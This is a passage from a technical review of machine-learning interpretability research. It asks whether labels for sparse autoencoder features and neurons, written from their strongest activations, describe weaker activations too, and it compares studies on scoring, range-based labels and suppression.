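A second theorem shows that gaps near the top grow faster than gaps lower down if the distribution of attention-weighted activations already has a longer upper tail. This is because the slope of the update changes with s at a rate of λγ² times the distribution's third central moment, which measures skew.

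In an example with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, seven of ten tokens have activation 0, two have 1 and one has 2. After one step, activations of 0, 1 and 2 become 0.40, 1.67 and 3.02. The gap between the lower two values grows from 1 to 1.27, and the gap between the upper two grows from 1 to 1.35. The strongest token gains most because it attends more to other strong tokens.

This stretching is temporary because, as activations grow, all the strong tokens attend almost entirely to the strongest one and receive nearly the same addition, so the ratios between them approach 1. Noise from the rest of the model limits the effect to gaps that are large relative to the overall spread. The theory does not explain why a distribution has a longer upper tail to begin with.

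Goldberg and colleagues found at least one such head for every concept in every model they tested, with a median of six per concept. They also measured the gap between the top 5 percent of activations and those between the 40th and 60th percentiles. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, removing the heads most aligned with the concept reduced this gap more than removing random heads did.

The theorems describe the activations, whatever caused them. If an atypical token starts with the highest activation, the same process preserves and enlarges its lead. The theorems can therefore explain why a tail is long, but the reasons for trusting the examples in it come from experiments.

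### Detecting known concepts from the tail

Goldberg and colleagues counted a concept as present in an image or text if the input's most strongly activating token exceeded a threshold chosen on separate data. They compared this detector with averaging over all tokens, using only the last token, a random token or a summary of the whole input, and asking the model directly.

Goldberg and colleagues' six main datasets had human labels for parts of each image or text. COCO has 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes, Pascal has 4,503 images labelled by object, and OpenSurfaces has 3,578 images. The texts are 8,868 student essays from PERSUADE, 2,232 reviews of Apple's El Capitan operating system, and 5,427 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which they inserted into emotionally neutral text.

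The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of true cases found and have a maximum of 1. The concept directions are linear classifiers in a Llama model with 11 billion parameters. The SAE features come from different models, CLIP for images and Gemma for text, so only the scores within each pair are comparable.

| Dataset | Concept direction, best alternative | Concept direction, strongest token | SAE feature, best alternative | SAE feature, strongest token |
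|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.579 | 0.578 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.485 | 0.479 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| PERSUADE | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.421 | 0.428 |
| El Capitan | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| GoEmotions | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.386 | 0.389 |

For concept directions, the strongest token beat the best alternative by 6 to 14 points. With other models and ways of finding directions, it came first in 47 of 48 comparisons on these datasets. But it came first in only one of eight comparisons on a partly synthetic set of sarcastic posts. Goldberg and colleagues suspect artefacts in the generated text but have not established the cause.

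Lowering the threshold made detection worse. For most concepts, the F1 score peaked when only the top 5 to 10 percent of activations on the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold. These percentages exclude background tokens, so they are not the same as the top 5 to 10 percent of an SAE feature's non-zero activations.

Part of this loss comes from relying on a single token. Suppose 2 percent of background patches exceed the threshold and an image has 250 patches. If the patches were independent, 99 percent of images without the concept would trigger the detector. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the detector still needs a threshold that very few background tokens exceed. That threshold excludes most of the tokens that people labelled as belonging to the concept. Their weaker activations are hard to distinguish from background individually,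 but they may be informative in combination.

The strongest tokens also helped to locate a concept within an image or text. Goldberg and colleagues replaced the general concept direction with the average of these tokens' states. On COCO and PERSUADE, this average matched the human-labelled regions at least as well as the general direction did under all nine methods they tried. In one photograph, the general direction for "person" highlighted jars and pans, while the average highlighted mainly the person. In that case the strongest tokens were less contaminated by correlated objects than the general direction was, although mixing might suggest the opposite.

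These results show that the tail can detect a concept already chosen, but labelling an unknown feature requires inferring the concept from the tail. Suppose the top images for a "person" direction all show skiers. Every image contains a person, so the tail detects people without false alarms, but someone labelling the direction from those images would probably write "skiing". Good detection is therefore compatible with narrowing. It is evidence against shift for these directions, because a tail full of images that lack the concept would cause false alarms.

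Goldberg and colleagues tested SAE features in an appendix and found that the strongest token no longer had an advantage. Its scores were within one point of the best alternative on all six datasets, and detection was about equally good wherever they placed the threshold. They suggest that SAE training suppresses weak responses and shrinks strong ones, which leaves less contrast between strong and moderate activations. Whatever the reason, the moderate activations of these features seem to be about as reliable as the strongest. This is reassuring about labels based on the strongest activations, but it weakens the argument for ignoring the rest.

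Goldberg and colleagues discarded SAE features that fired on almost everything, on nothing or too weakly, then chose the feature that best detected each known concept on validation data. This selection would also tend to exclude features whose strongest inputs did not match their usual concept, because they would detect that concept poorly.

### Hiding the weak activations

If a label fits only the strong activations, researchers could keep the label and ignore the weak ones. Templeton and colleagues think very weak activations have little meaning. They observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without increasing reconstruction error much.

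A more drastic version came up in a forum discussion of their work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI (2024) objects that the bridge label does not fit most of that feature's activations. In the comments, AIZI suggested treating each feature as active only above about half its maximum activation. The bridge feature would then count as active only when the text was very likely to be about the bridge.

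It is unclear how much this would hide. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 300 features were active on an average token, but many of them may have been far below half their maximum. AIZI proposes measuring the share of tokens on which at least one feature exceeds a given fraction of its maximum. If that share is small, the features above that fraction would leave most text unexplained.

The maximum is also an unreliable reference point because it depends on a single input. One token with a massive activation could raise a feature's maximum so much that every ordinary activation falls below half of it. The rule would then hide the core and keep only the atypical input. A percentile cutoff would be less sensitive to one extreme value.

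A commenter had already raised a more basic problem, which AIZI accepted as a limitation. Circuit analysis traces how features in one layer combine to produce features in later layers, and weak activations can contribute. Suppose a later feature adds the bridge feature to a positive-sentiment feature. When both are strong, their labels explain why the later feature fires. But it might also fire when both are at 40 percent of their maximum, and under the proposed rule it would appear to fire without a cause.

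The commenter instead proposed keeping the weak activations but weighting them by strength. The proposed measure divides the sum of a feature's activations on text about the bridge by the sum of all its activations, which reduces the expected-value plot to a single number.

The commenter also worried that a concept such as deception or a coding error might be spread over the weak activations of several features whose labels don't mention it. An experiment with a feature for code errors offers some evidence against this. Templeton and colleagues gave the model faulty code and set the feature to a negative value five times the size of its maximum. The model then predicted the output that correct code would have produced. If weak activations of other features had independently represented the error, the model should still have predicted an error, although such a large negative value may simply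 have overwhelmed them.

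## The view that top examples produce misleading labels

Critics of labelling features from their top examples argue that the label may depend on which texts the researcher searched. They also argue that, even within one dataset, the label may describe only the strongest activations.

### Different datasets suggest different meanings

The argument goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of an early language model from Google. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers in its final-layer summary of each one. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, the researchers read the ten sentences that activated it most within a collection.

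Neuron 221's top examples showed a clear pattern in each collection of text, but the pattern differed between collections. The top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences were about events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would probably have written a confident label, and that label would have depended on the collection.

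To find out how common such patterns were, two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both judges found a pattern | Judges disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
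| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The result for random directions is more troubling, because we have no reason to expect a random direction to mean anything. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the kind of sentence found furthest along a direction differs between collections. Second, similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a subject. Third, some people see patterns very readily; annotators' rates ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

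The 1 percent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest also made up 48 percent of all top-ten entries, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Massive activations could have a similar effect on an SAE's top examples. But the neurons' meanings still changed when the researchers left out the most distant 10 percent of sentences, so outliers were not the main cause.

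The results were less bleak when the researchers tested the whole range of activations. They divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. The frequency rose in all four collections or fell in all four for only about 1.6 percent of pairs, but this is still far more than chance would produce. Some directions therefore have a stable meaning that a list of ten sentences can hide.

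This study concerns neurons and random directions, whereas SAE training is designed to find directions that are more meaningful than either. It also compares tails across datasets, rather than a tail with its core. It shows how top examples can mislead, but not how often they do for SAE features.

### Scoring labels on top and random text

Scoring should catch a bad label if the texts used for scoring expose its faults. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work adapts. GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a label for the neuron. A second model, the simulator, used the label to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

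Random text often contains too few activations for this test, because most neurons and features rarely fire. If a feature fires on one token in 768, like the average feature of the news classifier's SAE, five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 0.4 activations on average. A score based on so few activations is almost meaningless. Scoring only on top examples, however, barely penalizes a label for also describing text on which the feature doesn't fire. In their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use both kinds of text.

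*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this method to SAEs, with five top excerpts and five random ones per feature. The paper calls this mixture a compromise and says that random text would ultimately be preferable with a large enough sample. The random excerpts had to contain some variation in the feature's activation, so they included a few ordinary activations. But large activations have the most influence on a correlation, so a label that fits only the largest ones can still score well. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, reports that more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. It takes such a score to mean only that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

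It turns out that a predictor can do fairly well on these tests without any label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, where each neuron's top excerpts come first in the file. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the others had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4, using the labels, managed 0.160. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, which flatters it, but a decomposition of the correlation shows why it works:

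r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations within excerpts, and r_b is the correlation between their excerpt averages. η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A rule that predicts one value for each excerpt has η̂ = 1, so the first term disappears and the score is r_b η. Taking excerpts from opposite ends of the activation range makes η large. A label then scores higher for separating the strongest activations from excerpts where the feature is inactive, which a label written from the strongest activations should do well.

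*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) also audited the same labels and found high error rates, even among the most confident ones.

### Labels that are too broad

One of the neurons in that work fires at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that a label covering every "stop" still gets a high score. The label has good recall because it covers the text that activates the neuron, but its precision is poor because the neuron doesn't fire on most other uses of the word. They expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

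A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the opposite error, where a label is too narrow. If a feature fires on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", a label that mentions only "don't" has high precision but low recall.

Top examples can lead to both errors, but only the second is a core-tail mismatch. The label "stop" is wrong about both the core and the tail because the labeller overlooked something the top examples had in common. Showing the labeller near misses such as "bus stop" would probably help, but adding weaker activations might not. A label that mentions only "don't" could result from narrowing, if all the "won't" cases activate the feature less strongly.

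Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision as well as recall, but GPT-4 was too expensive for the number of texts required. They instead used a cheaper method that describes a feature by short patterns of tokens. For each activating text, a program finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half strength or more, then replaces any token that doesn't matter with a wildcard. It builds the patterns from up to 16 random activations and measures recall on another 16.

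Of the two features Gao and colleagues display, one had patterns with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the other's had 0.06 and 0.05. Top examples cannot have caused the missed activations, because the patterns came from random examples. Some features may simply be hard to describe with token patterns. Gao and colleagues also say that many random activations of their features, especially in the SAE for GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept well.

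### Labels written from the whole activation range

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of examples changes the label. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text, mainly from SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A larger Llama model wrote each label from 40 activating contexts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked.

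The 40 contexts could be the feature's top examples, a random sample of all its activations, or a sample spread evenly over the range of activation strengths. In an SAE with 131,072 features, about 50 of them active per token, the average feature fires nearly 4,000 times in 10 million tokens. Forty top examples would then be about the strongest 1 percent of its activations.

Paulo and colleagues compared these choices on more than 500 features. They scored each label on 100 contexts that activated the feature, ten from each decile of its activations, and 100 that did not. Their two main tests were detection and fuzzing. In detection, the usual test, a language model uses the label to pick out the contexts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the context are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label.

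Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores. A label describing verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scoring model could match a marked "is" to the description, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in all sorts of text. People's ratings of how well labels fitted 700 contexts had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues also propose intervention scoring, which scores a label by the feature's effect on the model's output.

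Labels from top examples were better at rejecting inactive text, but they missed more of the activating text, and the misses increased quickly towards the weaker deciles. Their average accuracy was lower on both tests. Labels from random samples and from evenly spread samples had very similar scores, so including weaker activations seems to matter, but not exactly how they are chosen.

Two features from the paper's appendix show what can go wrong with each kind of label.

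| Feature | Examples used | Content of the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Top | Something that separates or protects, in physical, chemical or digital settings | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | Food and occasions involving it, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

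With equal numbers of activating and inactive contexts, a detection score is the average of the share of activating contexts recognised and the share of inactive ones rejected. The first buffer label scored 0.74, so the scoring model may have recognised as few as 48 of the 100 activating contexts. The second scored 0.93, so the model must have recognised at least 86. A reader of the first label would expect the feature to respond to a concept, but it also responds to words that merely share some letters with "buffer". This is a clear case of narrowing. It isn't shift, because the top examples are ordinary uses of the word.

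The food feature, by contrast, shows little sign of a mismatch between core and tail. Using the label from its top examples, the scoring model must have recognised at least 78 of the 100 activating contexts. These came from all ten deciles, so the label fits most of the core too. The whole-range label failed because the labelling model missed the common subject in a more varied set of examples. Disagreement between two labels therefore does not prove that a feature's core and tail differ, because one of the labels may be bad.

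Paulo and colleagues note that scoring only on the strongest activations would have hidden the whole effect. EleutherAI had earlier found the same pattern in GPT-2 SAEs, where labels from the top examples performed worse over the full range of activations.

### How reliable the scores are

Fuzzing scores have a weakness similar to that of top-and-random scores. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Neuronpedia usually crops activating examples to put the strongest token in the centre. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without reading the label, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The website does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. If the marks in the inactive examples are placed at random, the rule's expected accuracy drops to 0.880.

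Such shortcuts probably don't explain the results of Paulo and colleagues. Any cue in how the test marks tokens would help labels from top examples and labels from the whole range about equally, which would tend to shrink the difference between them. Detection, which doesn't mark tokens, gave the same result. Chen also found that the language models rarely followed the cue on the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer.

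Scores for individual features are less reliable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated label tests on two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, and counted a share below 0.5 as poor. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, the share for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. Changing the dataset also affected the scores, even between two general collections of web text, so the concern Bolukbasi and colleagues raised about BERT also applies to SAE labels.

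Average scores were much steadier. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four datasets. An average over 500 features is therefore fairly good evidence about how sampling affects labels, but the exact scores for the buffer and food features might change with another sample.

### Whether broader labels only absorb noise

People who regard weak activations as mostly noise can reply that broadening a label only makes it vaguer. EleutherAI itself says that weak activations tend to be less related to the "true" feature, particularly in SAEs with fewer features. Results from Gao and colleagues also give this view some support. Their top-K rule in effect sets small activations to zero, and token patterns had more than 1.5 times as much recall for top-K SAEs as for ordinary ones, with only slightly lower precision. The activations that the rule removes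 were apparently harder to describe than the rest.

The decile results partly support this. Accuracy fell in the weakest deciles for every kind of label, including those written from the whole range, so some weak activations probably don't fit any short description.

But noise alone cannot explain why whole-range labels had higher average accuracy. The weaker activations must have something recognisable in common that random text lacks. If they occurred on random text, a vaguer label that led the scoring model to accept 20 percent more of that text would also lead it to accept 20 percent more of the inactive text, and accuracy would at best stay the same. In line with this, labels assigned to the wrong features had a median score of 0.51, about what guessing gives.

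They might still have little in common. Paulo and colleagues drew the inactive contexts at random, and random text is so varied that even a loose label can exclude most of it. They acknowledge that these contexts cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain setting. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability (2026)* raises the related problem that a label can describe a feature adequately but also fit many others.

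The equal mix of activating and inactive contexts also favours broad labels. Most features fire in less than 0.1 percent of the dataset. Take two invented labels for a feature that is active in exactly 0.1 percent of contexts:

| Label | Activating contexts recognised | Inactive contexts rejected | Accuracy in an equal mix | Share of accepted contexts that are really active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
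| Broad | 90% | 95% | 0.925 | 1.8% |
| Narrow | 70% | 99% | 0.845 | 6.5% |

The broad label scores higher on the test, but in ordinary text the narrow label's predictions that the feature will fire are correct more than three times as often. Someone who wants to know everything that can activate a feature needs the broad label, while someone searching a large dataset for the concept may prefer the narrow one.

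The objection also fits some features better than others. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that the most interpretable features remain so across their whole activation range, while accuracy for the others falls sharply as activations weaken. The weak activations of the most interpretable features are therefore hard to dismiss as noise.

### Newer ways to choose examples and write labels

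Some researchers now mix the two kinds of example. Delisle and Tan did this and also tested their labels on harder inactive texts, those on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. This at least partly addresses the problem that random text is too easy a test.

Evaluation has been slower to change. The detection test used by van der Ben and colleagues still compares top-activating text with random text. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues say that studies using crowdsourced human judges typically show them only the strongest examples, which makes the results unreliable. They propose methods that lower the cost of testing a wider range of examples.

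Much of the recent work on writing labels addresses labels that are too broad, as in the "stop" example, rather than too narrow, as in the "buffer" example. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and don't account for features with several meanings. To fix this, they look for inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones and use them to try to disprove the label. This should expose a label that covers every "stop", but it helps less with a label that leaves out "Buffy", because the missing cases are activating texts.

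Other systems let a language model run its own experiments. *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several candidate labels for each feature instead of accepting the first. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar process. For each candidate label, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, measures the real activations, and revises the label. It repeats this for about five rounds.

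The first candidates in that loop still come from top activations, which limits the errors the loop can correct. If the label is too broad, some of the 12 positive texts will fail to activate the feature, and the agent will detect the problem. If the label is too narrow, all 12 may activate the feature, and the agent will find the missing cases only if one of its negative texts happens to activate it too. For the buffer feature, the negative texts would have to include a word such as "Buffy".

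Using activation strength to judge labels could push them further towards the tail. In one measure from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model uses a label to write two sets of texts, one meant to activate the feature strongly and the other weakly. Labels that produce a larger difference in activation score higher. A label that describes only the tail could score very well, since it tells the model how to produce the strongest activations. Labels written from texts generated to maximise activation have a similar problem. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* that these labels describe features worse than labels written from ordinary text.

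A small manual check gives some idea of how often automatic labels are too narrow. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post, examines 50 features of a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with labels from the software that Paulo and colleagues released. Nineteen labels failed. Seven were not sensitive enough, seven belonged to features that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too wordy.

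## The view that one label cannot cover a feature's whole range

Some researchers reject the assumption, shared by the two previous views, that a feature has one correct label. If a feature responds to one concept when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly, labels from the core and the tail can both be correct, each for its own range. Most of the evidence for this position comes from neurons, which often mix concepts. That evidence may not carry over to SAE features, because SAEs are designed to separate concepts.

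### Comparing activations between concepts

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with the neurons of the underlying model. It recorded how strongly each neuron and each SAE feature activated on different classes of labelled text in Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. One dataset contains news articles on world affairs, sports, business and science. Some of the plotted features activate about equally strongly on all four subjects, while others have partly or clearly separate activation ranges for different subjects.

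Their separability score puts a number on this. For a unit tested on k classes, it is

S = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

where fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on class i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy in bits. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. On the news dataset, the average was 0.366 for Gemma's neurons and 0.709 for an SAE with about 65,000 features.

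The square root in the score makes the separation look larger than it is. If the classes are equally common, the activation of a neuron that scores 0.366 supplies 13 percent of the information needed to identify the class, and the activation of a feature that scores 0.709 supplies 50 percent. These percentages are the squares of the scores.

A high average does not show that features carry different concepts at different strengths. A unit that activates on only one class scores 1 but needs only one label, and such units are probably more common among sparse features than among neurons. Even a feature with a separate range for each class may follow a single concept. For example, a feature for computers could fire weakly on business news and strongly on science news because science news has more to do with computers.

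### Choosing and describing the ranges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, also start from labelled classes, but work mainly with neurons, in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. For each class, they collect a neuron's activations and take the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. If the activations follow a normal distribution, this covers nearly 99 percent of them. They give a language model ten texts each from the bottom, middle and top of the range and ask what subject the texts share.

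In one Llama neuron's range for science and technology, the articles in the middle were about microprocessors, and those at the top were about Wi-Fi subscription plans and buying mobile phones. The language model assigned the top articles to business. This would fit a unit that adds up contributions, where business content raises a technology article's total. But the language model also received the class names and each text's position in the range, which may have influenced its answers.

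Ranges this wide overlap easily. Two classes with the same spread have separate ranges only if their means are at least five standard deviations apart. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, which fits the models fine-tuned on the task better than it fits Llama, which was not fine-tuned. On the news dataset, the overlap was more than half in 28 percent of the comparisons between classes in BERT and 56 percent in Llama. On a dataset of emotions, Llama's figure was 76 percent.

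La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, study neurons in image models and use each neuron's activations to set the boundaries between ranges. They sort a neuron's non-zero activations into five groups by size with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and take the smallest and largest activation in each group as the limits of a range. For each range, they then search for the formula of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose annotated image areas best match the areas where the neuron's activation lies in that range.

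One of these neurons narrows as its activation rises, responding to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. But k-means groups activations only by size, so its boundaries may not fall where the concept changes.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, do without boundaries. They predict an image neuron's activation as a weighted sum,

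s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that image x contains concept c. Their procedure adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would no longer improve the prediction enough. One neuron in the image model ResNet-50 fires most strongly on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less strongly on dogs. The snow concepts have large weights, so a single formula covers both ranges. Oikarinen and Weng consider this easier to read than five separate formulas of three concepts each. It also makes a prediction that separate labels for each range do not, which is that a dog in the snow should activate the neuron more than a dog or snow alone.

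*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) groups texts by content instead of activation strength. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from the strongest 1 percent of a unit's activations and sorts them into five groups of similar meaning. A language model then labels each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. Because all the excerpts come from the tail, the method can reveal several concepts there, but not a difference between the tail and the core.

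### Suppressing one range

If a range carries a concept, changing only the activations in that range should affect that concept and leave others intact. Haider and colleagues tested this by zeroing only the activations within one class's range, and compared the result with zeroing whole neurons. On the news dataset, they applied each method to 30 percent of the neurons in Llama's second-to-last layer. Both lowered accuracy on the target class by about 93 points. Zeroing only the range affected the other classes less but was still far from selective, lowering their accuracy by 48 points, compared with 66 for whole neurons.

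Fereidouni and colleagues tried a finer method on both neurons and SAE features. Within the same range of 2.5 standard deviations, they reduced each activation in proportion to the probability that it belonged to the target class. Suppose an activation of 60 is three times as likely on business news as on science news and never occurs on the other subjects. The probability that it belongs to business news is then 75 percent, so suppressing business reduces the activation by that proportion, to 15.

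The table shows their results for a Gemma SAE with about 65,000 features, 93 of them active at a time. Each selectivity score is the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text. AURA, an older method, weakens each selected feature by a fixed factor, whatever its activation.

| Method | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities | Average rise in perplexity |
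|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce by probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Zero the range | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| AURA | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Zero the whole feature | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 3.78 |

Targeting ranges helped less than this view implies. Zeroing only the range was more selective than zeroing the whole feature on three of the five datasets and slightly less selective on the other two. AURA, which does not use activation strength, was the most selective method on three datasets. It also chooses its features differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using ranges, but selective suppression evidently does not require them.

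The clearer advantage of methods limited to a range is that they do less harm to the model's general predictions. Any method that changes fewer activations would have some of this advantage. A fair control would zero the same number of each feature's activations, chosen at random.

Haider and colleagues also report a small test on SAE features, and zeroing the range did less harm there too. The test's perplexity figures are identical to some in Fereidouni and colleagues' paper, which shares several authors, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence about SAEs.

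### What the strength of an activation could mean

A feature's strong and weak examples can differ even when they share the same concept. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, as Templeton and colleagues suggested, or the degree to which it is present. Either of these, or a change of concept, can produce the same list of examples.

Suppose a feature activates most strongly on furious complaints and less strongly on polite refund requests. The weaker activation might reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the writer is angry, or it might reflect slight anger in the requests. The feature might also respond to refund requests as a separate concept. Adding a sentence to the polite requests would help distinguish these explanations.

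| Added sentence | If strength is confidence | If strength is degree | If refund requests are a separate concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer is definitely a little annoyed | Activation rises towards the top | Activation stays low | Little change |
| The writer is not annoyed at all | Activation falls to about zero | Activation falls to about zero | Little change |

Any added sentence also brings new words that could affect the feature, so each edit needs a control, such as a sentence about a different emotion. The labelled datasets in the range studies record the class of a text, but not how clear or how pronounced the concept is.

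Typicality ratings are another scale. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a bird feature might fire more strongly on "robin". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared SAE features with such ratings, mainly in the small model Gemma 3 270M. They placed each word in a short sentence beginning "This is a" and listed the features active on the word. They then measured how much the list for "bird" overlapped with the list for each kind of bird. In most categories, the overlap barely correlated with the human ratings.

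However, Bolik and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active, so a bird feature that fired at 10 on "robin" and 2 on "penguin" would count the same for both. Their result is about sets of features and does not show whether a single feature fires more strongly on more typical words. Ranking the words by one bird feature's activation would test that directly.

### Whether splitting always finds distinct groups

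Critics can object that any feature will appear to represent several concepts if its range is divided finely enough. K-means can split almost any set of numbers into five groups, and a language model will write five labels when asked for them.

La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85 percent of 128 neurons respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31 percent in earlier work that looked only at the highest activations. This increase may come largely from giving each neuron five labels instead of one. If each label had an independent 31 percent chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84 percent of neurons would have at least one such label. However, a neuron's labels are not really independent, and La Rosa and colleagues call their own judgements subjective.

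Their control with untrained networks is more convincing. In those networks, the method produced vague formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". In a trained network, such formulas described the weakest range for 93 percent of neurons and the next weakest for 37 percent, but almost never the three stronger ranges. The stronger ranges therefore contain something that random activations lack. Dividing the activations into 10 or 15 ranges mostly repeated existing labels rather than adding new concepts.

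Kopf and colleagues' results show how much a score can rise when a unit gets five labels and only the best one counts. They score a label by generating ten texts that match it and checking how often these activate the unit more than ordinary texts do. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of five labels scored 0.85 on average. When they replaced the labels with ones written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, whereas a single label would score about 0.5 by chance.

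The best labels for SAE features scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in Gemma. These scores may be too low, because the formula counts ties as failures and a sparse feature can tie by activating on neither text. The test is also unsuitable for labels of weak ranges, because a correct one should produce weak activations and the test gives higher scores to strong ones.

A better test would fix the ranges and labels on one set of inputs and then apply them to another. A reader who sees only the labels would predict which range each new activating input falls into. If the predictions are no more accurate than with the labels shuffled between ranges, the labels do not distinguish the ranges. If they are no more accurate than with a single label and the rule that more of the concept means a stronger activation, one graded concept is enough to describe the feature.

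Oikarinen and Weng's work on neurons comes closest to this. They fitted their formulas on 70 percent of the images and tested them on a separate 20 percent. On those test images, the predicted activations for ResNet-50 had an average correlation with the real ones of 0.29 when the concepts came from human image labels, and 0.38 when another model supplied them. The best existing method, which gives each neuron one label, reached 0.19. But that method bases its labels on the strongest activations, so a single label written for the whole range might have closed some of the gap.

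## Whether inputs built to maximise a feature reveal its meaning

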